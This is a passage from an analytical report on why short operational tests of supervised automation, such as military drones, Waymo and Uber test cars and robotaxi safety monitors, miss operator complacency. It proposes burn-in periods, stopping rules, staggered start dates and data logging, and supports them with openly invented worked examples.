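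Favaro and colleagues describe a more elaborate programme at Waymo, with 20 measures for preventing, detecting and responding to fatigue in test drivers. A camera system tracks the driver's eye closure, eye movement and head movement. If it detects fatigue or distraction, it may alert the driver with a tone, a vibrating seat and a flashing light, and send live video to trained people elsewhere, who rate the driver on a five-point scale from "not drowsy" to "extremely drowsy". Closing the eyes for more than four seconds is a sign of the highest level.

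The raters also watch every driver periodically, whether or not the camera system has raised an alarm. This avoids the main flaw in Uber's checks, because the raters score alert drivers as well as drowsy ones and a company can work out how common drowsiness is. The raters can't tell which videos the system has flagged, so they don't see drowsiness just because an alarm led them to expect it.

Drivers also rate their own sleepiness on a nine-point scale. Favaro and colleagues advise employers not to use these ratings to judge performance, because drivers would then have a reason to overstate their alertness. When a driver has not interacted with the car for some time, the car may also present a question about the road, which the driver answers by pressing a button on the steering wheel. If the driver fails to answer twice, support staff may intervene.

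In the paper, Waymo is less enthusiastic than the NTSB about adding a second person. It found that the passenger cannot see the driver's face well, may be busy with other work and can become drowsy too. Drivers took some pride in not appearing tired in front of a colleague and were reluctant to report people they liked. They also tended to assume that all was well until the other person spoke up. A second operator may still notice a hazard on the road, which was the NTSB's main concern, but relying on that person to report the driver's inattention looks unwise.

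Favaro and colleagues provide little evidence that the programme works. They describe it as the product of more than ten years of testing, but they do not compare drivers' alertness or missed hazards before and after any of the measures. They cite earlier research in which question-and-answer tasks helped only briefly, and they acknowledge that the accuracy and effectiveness of several methods need more validation for this kind of job.

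The programme also focuses mainly on fatigue. Its measures mostly address unintended lapses, and the paper says that it does not cover complacency in detail. The raters may flag phone use, but a wide-awake driver watching television could score "not drowsy" throughout. If operators receive the prompts during a burn-in but not in service, the test may also overstate how attentive the unit will be.

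Existing guidance suggests that drivers of late-stage prototypes may need less specialised training than drivers of early ones. Favaro and colleagues urge caution about this because a better system gives the driver less to do, which is directly relevant to complacency.

### Robotaxi monitors in 2025 and 2026

Recent official reports describe many crashes but contain very little about safety drivers' attention. In May 2026 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into Avride, which runs about 200 automated cars. The regulator had received 16 crash reports, one of which involved an injury. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059*, on Avride's later recall, gives the number of incidents behind the investigation as 21 and attributes the defect to the driving software.

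All 16 crashes happened with a safety monitor in the driver's seat, and the monitor tried to intervene in only one, according to The Next Web. This could reflect widespread complacency, but The Autopian was right to call inattention speculation. Many of the cars had changed lanes into the path of other vehicles, and even an attentive monitor might have had too little time to react.

Crash reports also leave out the crashes that monitors prevented. The same 16 crashes would be on record whether monitors had stopped 304 of 320 dangerous errors (95 per cent) or only four of 20 (20 per cent). To estimate the detection rate, the regulator would also need to know how often monitors took over successfully and which of those takeovers were necessary.

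The same limitation affects broader collections of crash reports. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, analysed crashes in which a car's automated driving system had been active during the previous 30 seconds. The presentation gives descriptive statistics and explicitly makes no claims about safety. There seem to be no reliable official figures on how attentively robotaxi monitors watch the road, or how their attention changes over months.

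### What regular review could have found

Uber could have learned much more from its cameras with little extra work. Suppose that supervisors had chosen one in 20 of the Tempe operator's runs at random and watched the whole recording of each. Over 73 runs, they would have watched about an hour and a half of video on average. They would have had a 98 per cent chance of detecting her phone use if she used her phone on every run, and about a 31 per cent chance if she used it on only one run in ten.

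Measuring a decline in an operator's attention is harder than catching a violation, because reviewers would need to sample each operator's first weeks as well as later ones and record what they saw even when the operator was doing nothing wrong. They would also need to account for software updates, since an operator may look away more often because the car has improved.

On public roads, reviewing drivers' behaviour also changes it. A supervisor who finds a driver watching television has to stop it, so nobody learns how the habit would have developed. Military testers can partly avoid this problem by running the burn-in in a simulator or on a closed range, where they can safely let an operator's attention lapse.

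## Why do short operational tests with new operators miss complacency?

A short operational test may end before the operators' habits have settled, and the test itself may keep them more attentive than they will be in service. Porter and colleagues gave the first reason when they recommended a burn-in period. A burn-in gives operators more experience with the system, but it doesn't remove the effects of being watched by an evaluator or kept busy by the test schedule, so its value depends on how much these effects keep operators alert during a test.

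### How testers run an operational test

In the US armed forces, operational test agencies plan and run these tests, and the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the programmes on a special list. DOT&E's *FY 2016 Annual Report* (2016) gives the main goal of the tests as understanding how new and upgraded systems will perform "under the stresses of realistic combat conditions". Bored operators become complacent when there is little stress, so testers with this goal have no obvious reason to look for complacency.

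Operational testers would still be responsible for finding complacency. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), developmental testing in the US Air Force centres on the safety of flight, while operational testing focuses on tactics and operating concepts. That focus includes whether a human monitor can do what the operating concept assumes.

According to Porter and colleagues, testers plan by listing the tasks the system should perform, deciding how to measure success, and identifying the conditions that might affect it. They then choose test points, which are particular combinations of conditions under which the troops will perform a task. The troops normally have to use the new system for the tasks they are given.

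Some operational tests are very short. DOT&E reported on a 2012 test aboard the USS New York, an amphibious transport ship, of whether the ship could conduct amphibious operations in a chemically contaminated environment. The test took four days, on 15 and 16 February and 27 and 28 March. It was not a test of supervised automation, and it was one part of a longer series for that class of ship, so it shows only how brief a single test event can be.

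Planning by test points also encourages variety. In its 2025 guidebook for developmental testers, the Department of Defense warns that repeating the same conditions would not adequately characterise an autonomous system, which might meet billions or trillions of combinations of conditions and scenarios. Even five conditions with three settings each make 243 combinations, which would take about 12 working weeks to test at two hours per combination. A planner with that list is unlikely to spend 100 hours on the same uneventful night watch, although that is when a bored supervisor would stop checking.

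### Are new operators more careful?

New operators are often wary of a system, which is the best-supported reason to distrust a short test. In the first two weeks of the Volvo trial, two of the three groups were less distracted with the automation than without it, but in the last two weeks they were more distracted with it. The MIT students who supervised simulated vehicles were also less attentive in their second session than in their first.

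Not all new operators are wary, though. The third Volvo group was often distracted from the start, and the Utah drivers were not notably more distracted when the automation was on. A test with new operators may therefore assess some units accurately but make others look more attentive than they will later be, and testers would not know in advance which units were which.

Operators who go straight from a training course to a test have also just heard about the system's limits. This may keep them watching, though the effect has not been proven. The two cautious Volvo groups were the ones whose training had stressed such limits, but they also differed from the third group in other ways, and training did not stop some of Google's volunteers from sleeping at the wheel.

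A burn-in should help with both problems, since novelty wears off and people forget briefings. It would help less if the unit received a refresher course on the system's faults the day before the formal test.

Inexperience can also hide complacency. Suppose new operators look at the right display in time for 95 per cent of failures but recognise only 70 per cent of the failures they look at, so they catch about two-thirds of all failures. Three months later they recognise 95 per cent of the failures they look at but look in time for only 70 per cent, so they still catch about two-thirds. They have become more skilled and less attentive, but a tester who compared only the detection rates would conclude that nothing had changed. Better training could no longer do much to reduce their misses.

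The first-failure effect may even make new operators look worse than experienced ones. People tend to respond worse to the first automation failure they see than to later ones, and in the 1989 radar experiment the aid significantly slowed students' responses only at its first failure. In a short test, an operator's first failure may be the only one. But an operator of a very reliable system may not have seen a failure even after six months, so a burn-in would not necessarily remove this effect.

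### Do operators behave better because someone is watching?

Operators in a test know that evaluators will judge the system and may suspect that the crew will be judged too, so they probably try harder.

This idea looks doubtful because cameras did not prevent gross inattention among Google's volunteers or in Uber's test car. People may ignore a camera once they conclude that nobody looks at the recordings.

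An evaluator in the same room is harder to ignore than a camera. Waymo's test drivers, for example, did not like to appear tired in front of a colleague. An observer plausibly makes operators check a system more often, and probably has a larger effect than a camera, but the Waymo example doesn't show how large the effect is.

A burn-in would not remove the effect of being observed. If a unit uses a system for two months on its own and evaluators arrive on the first morning of the formal test, operators who had almost stopped checking may start again. The test would then miss their complacency, even though they had used the system long enough to develop it.

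Recording data quietly from the beginning could reduce this problem. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?* (2021), a workshop report from a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security research, recommends testing systems in a context that matches their use. Among other things, it suggests collecting data passively within software already in the field, which does not disturb the operator. Testers could then compare how often operators opened a page or queried a track before and after the evaluators arrived. A sudden rise would be a fairly direct measure of the effect of being watched.

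### Do immature systems keep operators alert?

Systems often reach operational testing with known faults. In one of its annual reports, DOT&E complained that many programmes "unfortunately choose to progress to operational testing" with significant problems from earlier tests still unresolved. Operators who see a system fail every few hours have good reason to watch it closely.

In the life-support experiment, students who had seen the aid fail early checked it more thoroughly afterwards, which gives this explanation reasonable support. A sensible operator would also check a system more often if it failed more often.

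Frequent failures don't guarantee close attention if people have other work to do. In the 1993 flight simulation, participants using the less reliable of the two systems with constant reliability did not detect a significantly higher proportion of failures than those using the more reliable one, though the groups were small.

If an immature system's faults do keep operators alert, a burn-in on an early version could make them more watchful than they would be in service. Operators who spend eight weeks correcting the system every hour learn to watch it closely, and their attention might not fade until some time after the developers have fixed the faults. Only the weeks spent with a version about as reliable as the one that will enter service would then count towards a realistic burn-in.

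### Crowded schedules and compulsory use

Troops, aircraft and test ranges are expensive, so testers have an incentive to schedule events close together. An operator who has to deal with something every few minutes may have no chance to get bored.

But this explanation has the weakest support. Porter and colleagues note that current operational tests are often limited to relatively low-intensity scenarios, which are almost the opposite of a crowded schedule. And in the 1993 experiment, people missed far more failures when they had other tasks than when they only watched the gauges. A crowded test might therefore reveal more complacency than ordinary service would.

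The effect of a full test schedule on checking probably depends on what the events are. If the system requires a decision every five minutes, the operator has to keep returning to it, whereas radio calls and reports at the same rate draw the operator's attention elsewhere. Two tests with equally full schedules could therefore have opposite effects on checking.

Porter and colleagues also describe performance as poor when workload is very low or very high, and fairly steady in between. At high workloads, operators may drop some of their monitoring or check the displays too slowly. A test at a moderate pace could miss both this problem and boredom. Testers who made the schedule busier to find the upper limit of workload would move even further from the quiet conditions that worry IDA.

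Some Volvo drivers apparently stopped using their system, but cautious operators can't do that in a test where everyone has to use it. Their results stay in the average and may make the unit look more attentive.

Porter and colleagues doubt that military use is compulsory in practice, because troops often leave equipment behind, turn it off or ignore it despite instructions to use it. They base this on private conversations and give no figures. They recommend that tests include some events in which operators can choose whether to use the system, since testers can't otherwise learn whether operators would rely on it in the wrong situations. Their argument is a good reason to test voluntary use, but it is not evidence that compulsory use hides complacency. A burn-in period in which commanders insist on the system would also fail to show how operators would use it if they had a choice.

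### A few days contain too few failures

Even if operators behave in a test exactly as they will in service, the system may not fail while the testers are there. Suppose it fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours on average, and runs day and night through a four-day test. The chance of at least one dangerous failure in those 96 hours is:

1 − e^(−96/1,000) ≈ 9%

Running ten copies of the system together would raise this to about 62 per cent, but one failure provides very little evidence about a detection rate. A unit that catches 90 per cent of failures will probably catch it, but a unit that catches only half has an even chance of catching it too.

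Catching five failures out of five would be fairly good evidence against a detection rate as low as 50 per cent, because a unit with that rate would do so only 3 per cent of the time. But a single system would take an average of 5,000 hours, or almost seven months of continuous running, to produce five failures. Even a unit that catches 90 per cent of failures would miss at least one of the five about 41 per cent of the time.

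Short tests can also miss complacency because they contain very few of the dangerous failures whose detection they are supposed to measure. Such failures can be rare even in a system with enough minor faults to keep operators on guard. A long burn-in may add a few to the data if someone records them, but a short test that follows it will still contain almost none. Testers who want to measure a detection rate have to introduce failures on purpose.

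### How much of a slow decline would a short test see?

A simple illustration shows how much could depend on time alone. Suppose operators' checking starts at a level C₀ and falls towards a plateau C∞, closing the same fraction of the remaining gap each day. After t days of use, the level of checking is:

C(t) = C∞ + (C₀ − C∞)e^(−t/τ)

Here τ is the time constant, the time in which about 63 per cent of the decline takes place. The share of the decline that has happened by day t is:

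1 − e^(−t/τ)

With a time constant of two weeks, a three-day test would end after 19 per cent of the decline and a four-week test after 86 per cent.

The three-day test would actually do worse than this if the testers reported one figure for the whole test, because the figure would include the first day, when operators had hardly changed. Averaging the formula over a test of T days gives:

1 − (τ/T)(1 − e^(−T/τ))

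If the decline has a time constant of two weeks, the average decline over a three-day test is only 10 per cent of the full decline. The table compares this case with a much faster and a much slower decline.

| Time constant | Decline by the end of a 3-day test | Average decline during a 3-day test | Decline by the end of a 4-week test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 95% | 68% | almost 100% |
| 2 weeks | 19% | 10% | 86% |
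| 90 days | 3% | 2% | 27% |

Suppose also that the detection rate falls in step with checking, from 90 per cent for new operators to 50 per cent at the plateau. With a two-week time constant, operators would catch about 86 per cent of failures on average during a three-day test. If the testers staged 20 failures, the operators would catch about 17, compared with 18 if their detection rate had not fallen, and the testers could not distinguish such a small difference from chance.

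Testers also could not find the plateau by projecting the early trend forward, because very different declines can produce the same detection rate after three days. Suppose two units both start by detecting 90 per cent of faults. If the first unit's rate falls towards 50 per cent with a two-week time constant, and the second's falls towards 80 per cent with a two-day time constant, both will be at about 82 per cent after three days. The first unit's rate will then fall by about another 32 percentage points, which is a serious problem, while the second's will fall by only about 2.

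The two-week time constant is an assumption. The Volvo trial divided each group's month into two halves, which is not enough to estimate a curve, and it studied drivers rather than soldiers at a console. If the real time constant is about a day, a short test is nearly good enough, but if it is 90 days, even a four-week test misses most of the decline.

It also matters whether habits depend on days or on hours of use. Suppose operators normally use a system for two hours a day, so that a two-week time constant equals 28 hours of use. A three-day test with 12-hour shifts would give them 36 hours. If only hours matter, about 72 per cent of the decline would occur during the test, compared with 19 per cent if only days matter. The third Volvo group, with its heavy early use, gives some reason to take the effect of hours seriously. But several long days in a row might not have the same effect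 as weeks of routine, particularly if operators learn over those weeks that nobody minds when a check is late.

A short test can also be spread over a long period. Almost six weeks separated the two halves of the USS New York test. If a crew used an automated system every day during such a gap, a decline with a two-week time constant would be more than 90 per cent complete when the second half began. Testers could compare the same people before and after the gap with only four days of formal testing.

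### What if complacency appears within an hour?

The exponential illustration assumes a slow decline, but participants in the 1993 flight simulation missed most of the automation's failures within 20 minutes. A short test can find problems that develop this fast, provided it contains enough failures and gives the operators their usual other work. It can also find a vigilance decrement if each session lasts as long as a real watch. Four one-hour sessions would be a poor guide to performance in the fourth hour of a night shift. Some operators will be inattentive from their first day, and finding them doesn't require a two-month wait. But a short test can't show how operators' checking will change from one week to the next.

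A short test that finds complacency has still found something important, and officials should not dismiss the result because the operators were new. The opposite result is much less informative. Suppose half of all units will become seriously complacent in service. Suppose also that a short test detects 40 per cent of these units in advance, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. If a unit fails the test, the chance that it will become complacent rises from 50 to 89 per cent. If it passes, the chance falls only to 39 per cent:

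(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 39%

These figures are invented, but the imbalance will appear whenever a test misses many complacent units and rarely flags attentive ones. Testers could therefore run a short test first and save the burn-in for systems that pass it. If the people monitoring a system miss half its failures in the first week, changing its design or the way it is operated would help more than another two months of use.

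### What official guidance says about operator experience

Several provisions of the Department of Defense's 2024 manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems could help testers find complacency. The manual calls for quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, which could include eye tracking. It also requires testing to continue after a system enters service and directs programme managers to set criteria for when further testing is needed.

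However, the manual does not set a minimum level of operator experience or a minimum test length, and it does not mention complacency. The changes expected to prompt a new evaluation are those in the system, its data, its environment or the threat. If a unit's operators gradually stopped checking, that would not clearly count as any of these changes, even though it might increase the danger as much as a faulty software update.

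In its September 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense gives more specific advice on systems that a person monitors. It says testers should assess whether the system can detect anomalies and alert the human, and whether the human responds effectively. This advice is useful but omits the most difficult case, in which the system does not detect its own failure or, as in the Tempe crash, warns the operator too late. If a test measured only responses to alerts, a unit could get a perfect score even if its operators never looked at the system unprompted.

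The guidebook partly makes up for this by also instructing testers to evaluate the system both with and without human interaction, including cases where an expected intervention never comes. Such a test would show the consequences of a missed failure without first making anyone complacent, but it can't show how often operators will miss one.

The guidebook is less clear about experience. It says that people's trust in autonomous systems varies with their experience, training and personality, and leaves it to military leaders to manage these differences. It also suggests measuring how well people and autonomous systems work together as operators gain experience. A tester could cite this suggestion to justify repeated measurements, but the guidebook's sections on trust and human-autonomy teaming don't specify how long to wait between them, or discuss complacency, burn-in periods or the length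 of tests. These omissions are less surprising than the manual's, because the guidebook is mainly for developmental testers.

Official advice covers excessive trust in more detail. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what a system can do, among the areas where testing is critical to avoid costly rework. The ARLIS report tells developers and testers to ask whether operators rely on a tool inappropriately. Porter and colleagues propose measuring trust separately for each task and set of conditions, because people asked whether they trust a system commonly answer that it depends.

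Calibrating trust would help with operators who overestimate a system. But operators who judge a very reliable system accurately may still check it rarely, so testers would also have to measure how often operators check it.

The 2025 guidebook also warns that when a system keeps learning after deployment, test results provide only a snapshot of its performance. The warning is about the algorithm, but operators also keep learning after deployment, even when the software doesn't change. If a programme already plans to retest its software at intervals, testers could measure operators' checking at the same time for little extra cost.

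## How long should a burn-in period be, and what should be recorded?

Nobody seems to have published a tested length for a burn-in period. Porter and colleagues ask only for a "long" one. Testers can set the length in advance or continue until operators' checking has leveled off. Waiting for a plateau is better for a new system, though it requires much more data and can still mislead.

### Published figures on how fast people adapt

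The closest figures come from several studies of drivers getting used to automation, which Mbelekani and Yang (2023) summarise in *Long-term behavioural adaptation and learning curve of humans interacting with AVs*. In a month-long study by Weinberger and colleagues (2001), most drivers said they were comfortable with adaptive cruise control after about two weeks or 2,800 kilometres. Beggiato and colleagues (2015) had drivers use a similar system ten times over two months, and the drivers' trust and understanding were steady by the fifth time. Forster and colleagues (2019) studied a more highly automated system over five blocks of use and found that behaviour stabilised after the second.

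These results could justify a burn-in period of anywhere from a couple of sessions to a month. They mostly describe how people learn to use and trust a system rather than how often they check it. A driver who becomes comfortable after two weeks may only then begin to look away, so two weeks seems more like a minimum than a recommendation.

Mbelekani and Yang connect these findings with the "power law of practice", under which people improve quickly at first and then more and more slowly. They describe the improvement as eventually levelling off, but a strict power law never becomes quite flat. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an operator's checks per hour after t weeks are:

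C(t) = 12t^(−0.3)

The operator makes 12 checks an hour in week 1, 6.4 in week 8 and 6.0 in week 10. The rate would then fall by more than a third, to 3.7 in week 52, although a tester could easily mistake the small change between weeks 8 and 10 for a plateau. The exponential decline used earlier to illustrate short tests does level off, but a few weeks of noisy data may not show which of the two curves an operator is following. In practice, a plateau means that the rate of checking is changing too slowly to affect the decision about the system, and somebody should measure the rate again a year later.

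### A fixed length or a stopping rule?

A fixed length is easy to write into a contract and lets testers book ranges and aircraft months ahead. It also makes it harder for officials to end the burn-in early when the results happen to look good.

Its weakness is that testers have to guess how fast habits change. If checking declines exponentially with time constant τ, 90 per cent of the decline has happened when:

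1 − e^(−t/τ) = 0.9, which gives t = τ ln 10 ≈ 2.3τ

This takes just under five weeks with a time constant of two weeks, and about 30 weeks with a time constant of 90 days. A fixed burn-in of eight weeks would be longer than necessary in the first case and far too short in the second.

A stopping rule adapts the burn-in to the operators, but nobody knows in advance when it will end. Testers can limit this uncertainty by setting a minimum and maximum length, such as 4 and 16 weeks. If checking is still falling at the maximum, they can run the test anyway and report that the result is probably too favourable because the operators had not settled.

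### Days, hours or uneventful uses?

Testers also have to choose a unit for measuring the burn-in period. Calendar time is the simplest, but operators may use the automation very little in a month. Participants in one group of the Volvo trial averaged only 16 minutes with it over four weeks.

Counting hours of automated operation avoids this problem. Counting uneventful uses, meaning tasks that the system completes without a failure the operator notices, fits the theory that people check less because nothing goes wrong. The two measures can easily rank crews differently. Suppose one crew supervises ten 12-hour patrols in a month and another supervises 200 patrols of 15 minutes. The first crew has 120 hours of experience and the second has 50, but the second has seen 20 times as many patrols end safely.

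The abstract of *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, a paper on the Volvo trial, suggests that heavy exposure may explain why one group was distracted so early, but the effect could come from either the hours of use or the number of uneventful uses.

Testers could find out which unit matters by randomly giving some operators twice as many hours as others over the same weeks. Hours are the useful unit if both groups check equally often after the same number of hours, while calendar time matters more if they check equally often on the same date. Until someone has done this, it would be sensible to set a minimum for all three units. Testers should also record when each operator last noticed a failure, because one early failure kept people checking more carefully for the rest of the life-support experiment.

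### What to compare and what to log

Recording should start on the first day, while operators are still new to the system. Connected Automated Driving's *FESTA Handbook Version 7* (2019), a guide to field trials of vehicle technology, warns that researchers often allow only a short baseline, the period without the system. It recommends making the baseline as long as the period with the system, so that both include the same kinds of variation, such as changes of season.

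A burn-in period needs two baselines. The first is how operators check the automation during their first days with it. The second is how they do the same job without the automation, measured at intervals, which helps show whether a later change is related to the automation.

*Behavior change over time when driving with adaptive cruise control* reports that, among ten people who drove for four weeks, overall disengagement from driving rose more with cruise control than without it. But phone handling and driving with both hands off the wheel rose only in manual driving. The overall measure also included use of other electronic devices, which presumably accounts for the difference. A tester who logged only phone handling would have missed the increase with cruise control, so it is safer to record activities separately and combine them later.

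The table lists what testers could log and how each record might mislead them.

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted checks, such as pages opened or tracks queried | How often operators seek evidence | Operators may open a page without reading it |
| Gaze | Attention to displays that need no click | Operators may look without taking anything in |
| Responses to prompts | Slow or missing responses | Operators may learn to clear a prompt and look away again, as Tesla drivers did |
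| Overrides | Whether operators act on problems | Overrides also fall when the software improves |
| Other activities | What competes for attention | Operators may save them for safe moments |
| System errors, software version and workload | How often operators needed to act, and what changed | Some errors go undetected by everyone |

Several kinds of record together are more convincing than any one alone. Omozik, Yang and colleagues used gaze, seating position, other activities and self-reports to identify phases of initial contact and familiarisation among 41 participants. A concealed human driver simulated the automation. Participants were allowed to do other things while the car drove, so relaxing was not complacency, but the same combination of signals could help show when a supervising operator has settled in.

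### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Three operators each supervise a patrol drone for 40 hours a week and need to notice a failure within about ten minutes. Testers divide each operator's week into 240 ten-minute periods. They record the percentage of periods in which the operator checks the drone's position against an independent sensor at least once.

Before the burn-in begins, the testers choose a four-week window and a margin of five percentage points. At the end of each window, they fit a straight line to each operator's four weekly figures. If these are y₁ to y₄, the fitted change from the first week to the last is:

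0.9(y₄ − y₁) + 0.3(y₃ − y₂)

The burn-in ends when this change is less than five points in either direction for every operator. The table gives the weekly percentages, with the fitted change in brackets.

| Operator | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92, 78, 69, 63 (−29) | 59, 58, 57, 57 (−2) | 57, 56, 57, 56 (−1) |
| B | 90, 87, 83, 80 (−10) | 76, 73, 69, 66 (−10) | 63, 62, 61, 61 (−2) |
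| C | 58, 60, 59, 59 (+1) | 60, 58, 59, 59 (−1) | 59, 60, 58, 59 (−1) |

Operator A settles quickly, B takes much longer, and C checks relatively little from the start. The burn-in ends after week 12. If the testers had looked only at the average fitted change, they would have stopped after week 8, when it was about four points, even though Operator B was still losing ten points every four weeks.

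The average level of checking fell from 80 per cent in week 1 to 67 in week 4, 61 in week 8 and 59 in week 12. A test in the first week would have been badly misleading, but a fixed burn-in of eight weeks would have been almost good enough. The last four weeks took 480 operator hours and changed the average by only two points. A stopping rule always adds time like this, because testers need a stretch of flat data to recognise a plateau. It may be best to use the rule with the first unit that receives a system, then give later units a fixed burn-in based on the first unit's results.

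Real figures would also be much less smooth. If an operator checks in 60 per cent of periods, chance alone gives each weekly figure a standard error of about 3.2 points:

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 240) ≈ 0.032

The fitted change then has a standard error of about 4.2 points. A perfectly steady operator would exceed the five-point margin about a quarter of the time, while an operator who was losing ten points would pass about one time in eight. In a unit of eight steady operators, all would pass together only about 11 per cent of the time. These calculations treat the periods as independent, but an operator who skips one check may well skip the next, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

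Testers could use longer windows, or fit all the operators in one statistical model that allows individual trends but pulls extreme ones toward the group average. They should choose the method before they see the data and apply it only at the end of each window. Applying it every week would give them many more chances to end the burn-in by chance.

More operators would make the average more precise, and Connected Automated Driving cites an analysis from a European field trial that found adding drivers more effective than extending data collection. But a long burn-in is still needed, because adding operators doesn't make anyone's habits settle sooner.

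Once operators' checking has settled, testers can run the formal test with staged failures. They could also give a military unit the same short test before and after burn-in, as AAA Foundation's Utah project did with an experimental session before and after participants' weeks of commuting. However, a failure in the first test might make operators more watchful for weeks. To avoid this, testers could stage early failures only for a separate group and measure everyone else's checking without staged failures.

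### Why operators should start on different dates

If every operator starts on the same day, they all gain experience as the calendar advances. A drop in checking during week 9 might then come from experience, a software update, winter weather or a quieter mission. Starting groups of operators on staggered dates lets testers compare operators who have different amounts of experience but are working on the same day.

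Suppose three groups start four weeks apart, and the developers update the software in week 9. The table gives invented figures for the share of ten-minute periods in which each group made a check.

| Date | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of week 8 | 60% after 8 weeks' use | 68% after 4 weeks' use | Not yet started |
| End of week 12 | 50% after 12 weeks' use | 51% after 8 weeks' use | 59% after 4 weeks' use |

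Most of the first group's fall in checking, from 60 to 50 per cent of periods, comes from something that changed between the two dates. Operators with eight weeks' experience checked in 60 per cent of periods before the update and 51 per cent after it, and operators with four weeks' experience show the same nine-point difference. Experience therefore accounts for only about one point of the first group's ten-point fall. Testers who had only the first group's data might blame the fall on growing experience.

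A change that follows an update could be due to the weather instead. Developers could separate the two effects by installing the update on half the consoles first. To account for seasonal effects, Connected Automated Driving suggests using a control group, keeping a trial short enough to fit within one season, or running it for more than a year.

Staggering the starting dates works only if the groups are otherwise alike, which the Volvo trial's three groups were not. Testers should therefore assign operators to starting dates at random. Keeping the groups apart where possible would also help, since newcomers who share a control room with experienced operators may copy their habits on the first day.

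### Updates, departures and incentives

An update during the burn-in may change how often the system fails, which may in turn change how operators check it. The simplest solution is to freeze the software. If that is impractical, testers can require another full window of steady behaviour after any update that changes how the system performs or what operators see.

The Department of Defense's manual already requires test plans to describe when developers retrain a model, track versions of data and models, and relate changes in performance to earlier tests. Testers could add how operators check the system to the same record. Connected Automated Driving's *Test study design and operations execution documentation* recommends noting the dates of each phase, how participants were briefed, and special events such as strikes or unusual weather. These notes take almost no effort to make at the time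 and are very hard to reconstruct later.

Staff turnover can hide a decline in checking, because new operators raise the average while everyone else checks less. Tracking each operator separately reveals the decline. But units in service also have newcomers. If a unit replaces a tenth of its operators every month and habits take two months to settle, about a fifth of its operators will still be forming habits at any time. The formal test should therefore include a similar mix of new and experienced operators, and report results for the experienced ones separately.

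People who leave early may also differ from those who stay, a problem that Connected Automated Driving lists as a threat to any field trial. If the most bored operators ask for a transfer, those who remain could make the system look safer than it is. Testers can at least compare the early records of the two groups.

If commanders reward operators for opening more pages, operators will open more pages, whether or not they read them. Porter and colleagues worry that developers could game a test in much the same way, and recommend using several measures of each task without telling developers exactly how testers will score them. Something similar could work for operators. They should know that the system records them, but testers could withhold individual scores from the people who decide promotions.

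### Recording data inside the system

Porter and colleagues want almost every autonomous system to have a "built-in infrastructure for recording data", or BIRD. Instruments inside the machine record what it sensed, what it did and, where possible, the steps in between. The rest of the infrastructure securely collects, transmits and stores these records so that testers can use data from exercises and real missions as well as formal tests.

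They argue that people could not record the conditions and responses at every test point by hand. The work would overwhelm the workforce, and human descriptions would be too coarse, since the software may distinguish between situations that look the same to a person. They recommend recording many channels early on, then fewer once testers know which ones matter.

The proposal is mainly meant to explain the machine's decisions. A burn-in also requires records of the operator, such as which displays were open, where the operator looked and how long each response took. With both records on one clock, testers could find the moments when the system went wrong and check whether the operator noticed. They could then count how many errors the operator caught, a figure that public reports of robotaxi crashes don't include for safety monitors.

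However, a recorder can't identify every error. If the drone misjudges its position and records the wrong one, its log will look normal, so testers need an independent measurement. Dangerous failures would also be rare. Eight operators working 40 hours a week for 12 weeks would supervise the system for a total of 3,840 hours, and a system that fails once in 1,000 hours would fail only about four times in that period.

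Recording also creates a security risk. Porter and colleagues warn that an adversary might partly reverse-engineer the system by reading the data, or corrupt its training or evaluation by altering them. They want programmes to include the infrastructure in their formal requirements from the start, since adding it to a finished system is much harder.

Porter and colleagues also suggest that data from less structured events, which could include a burn-in, might fill some of the gaps in a formal test plan. This works only if testers know the conditions of each event and keep operators' early and late data separate. Pooling all 12 weeks would mix data from operators who were still new and attentive with data from after they had settled in, which is the state the burn-in was meant to produce.

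### What could replace a burn-in?

Those 3,840 hours are roughly two years of work for one person, and the burn-in may delay the system by three months. The burden is smaller if operators use the system for training or low-risk work they would have done anyway, but testers still have good reason to look for a less demanding alternative.

The quickest alternative to a long burn-in is to use existing users. A programme testing an upgrade can compare new operators with people who have used the earlier version for years. Connected Automated Driving notes that comparing groups at one point in time is faster and cheaper than following the same people, and loses fewer participants, but that participants' previous experience can affect the results. Long-serving operators may also be the ones who liked the system or were good at the job. They can replace a burn-in if the upgrade barely changes what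 they supervise, but an entirely new system has no existing users.

Simulators can give operators many hours and many uneventful uses of a system in a short time, and testers can introduce failures that would be too dangerous in the field. They are reasonable for estimating how fast habits change with hours of use, but it is much less clear that they can replace weeks of ordinary life in a unit. Connected Automated Driving considers controlled tests too short to study long-term acceptance, and points out that participants tend to do what they are told. Operators who know that no aircraft can crash may also check less than they would at work, or they may check more because the session is a special occasion.

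Limited fielding gives operators experience with real work before officials approve everything the system can do. Porter and colleagues compare it to medical training, in which new doctors begin with low-risk tasks under close supervision. A drone might at first do only reconnaissance while recording what it would have done with its riskier capabilities. If those decisions look sound, officials approve the next capability and gradually reduce supervision. The Institute for Defense Analyses also proposes "evidence-based licensure", in which an authority permits use within limits supported by testing. In some cases, the authority certifies only particular combinations of people and systems.

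Limited fielding could replace much of a separate burn-in, because operators use the real system in real conditions. But this depends on operators supervising the system as closely as officials think they do. After months of safe reconnaissance, operators may have stopped checking a drone by the time it is considered for a riskier task. Testers should therefore measure how closely operators check the drone before each new approval, and again afterwards, since they may not supervise an armed drone the way they supervised an unarmed one.

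**Monitoring after release** can follow operators for far longer than any burn-in. The Department of Defense, in its guidebook for developmental testers, recommends testing systems after acceptance with data logging, telemetry and user feedback. It acknowledges that this takes staff and money, may disrupt operations and raises security and privacy concerns. Of these alternatives, only monitoring is likely to detect a slow decline lasting a year or more. It comes too late to inform the decision to field the system, so a programme that relies on it needs to set a level of checking below which it will retrain operators, change the system or restrict its use.

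## How can testers stage failures without putting operators on alert?

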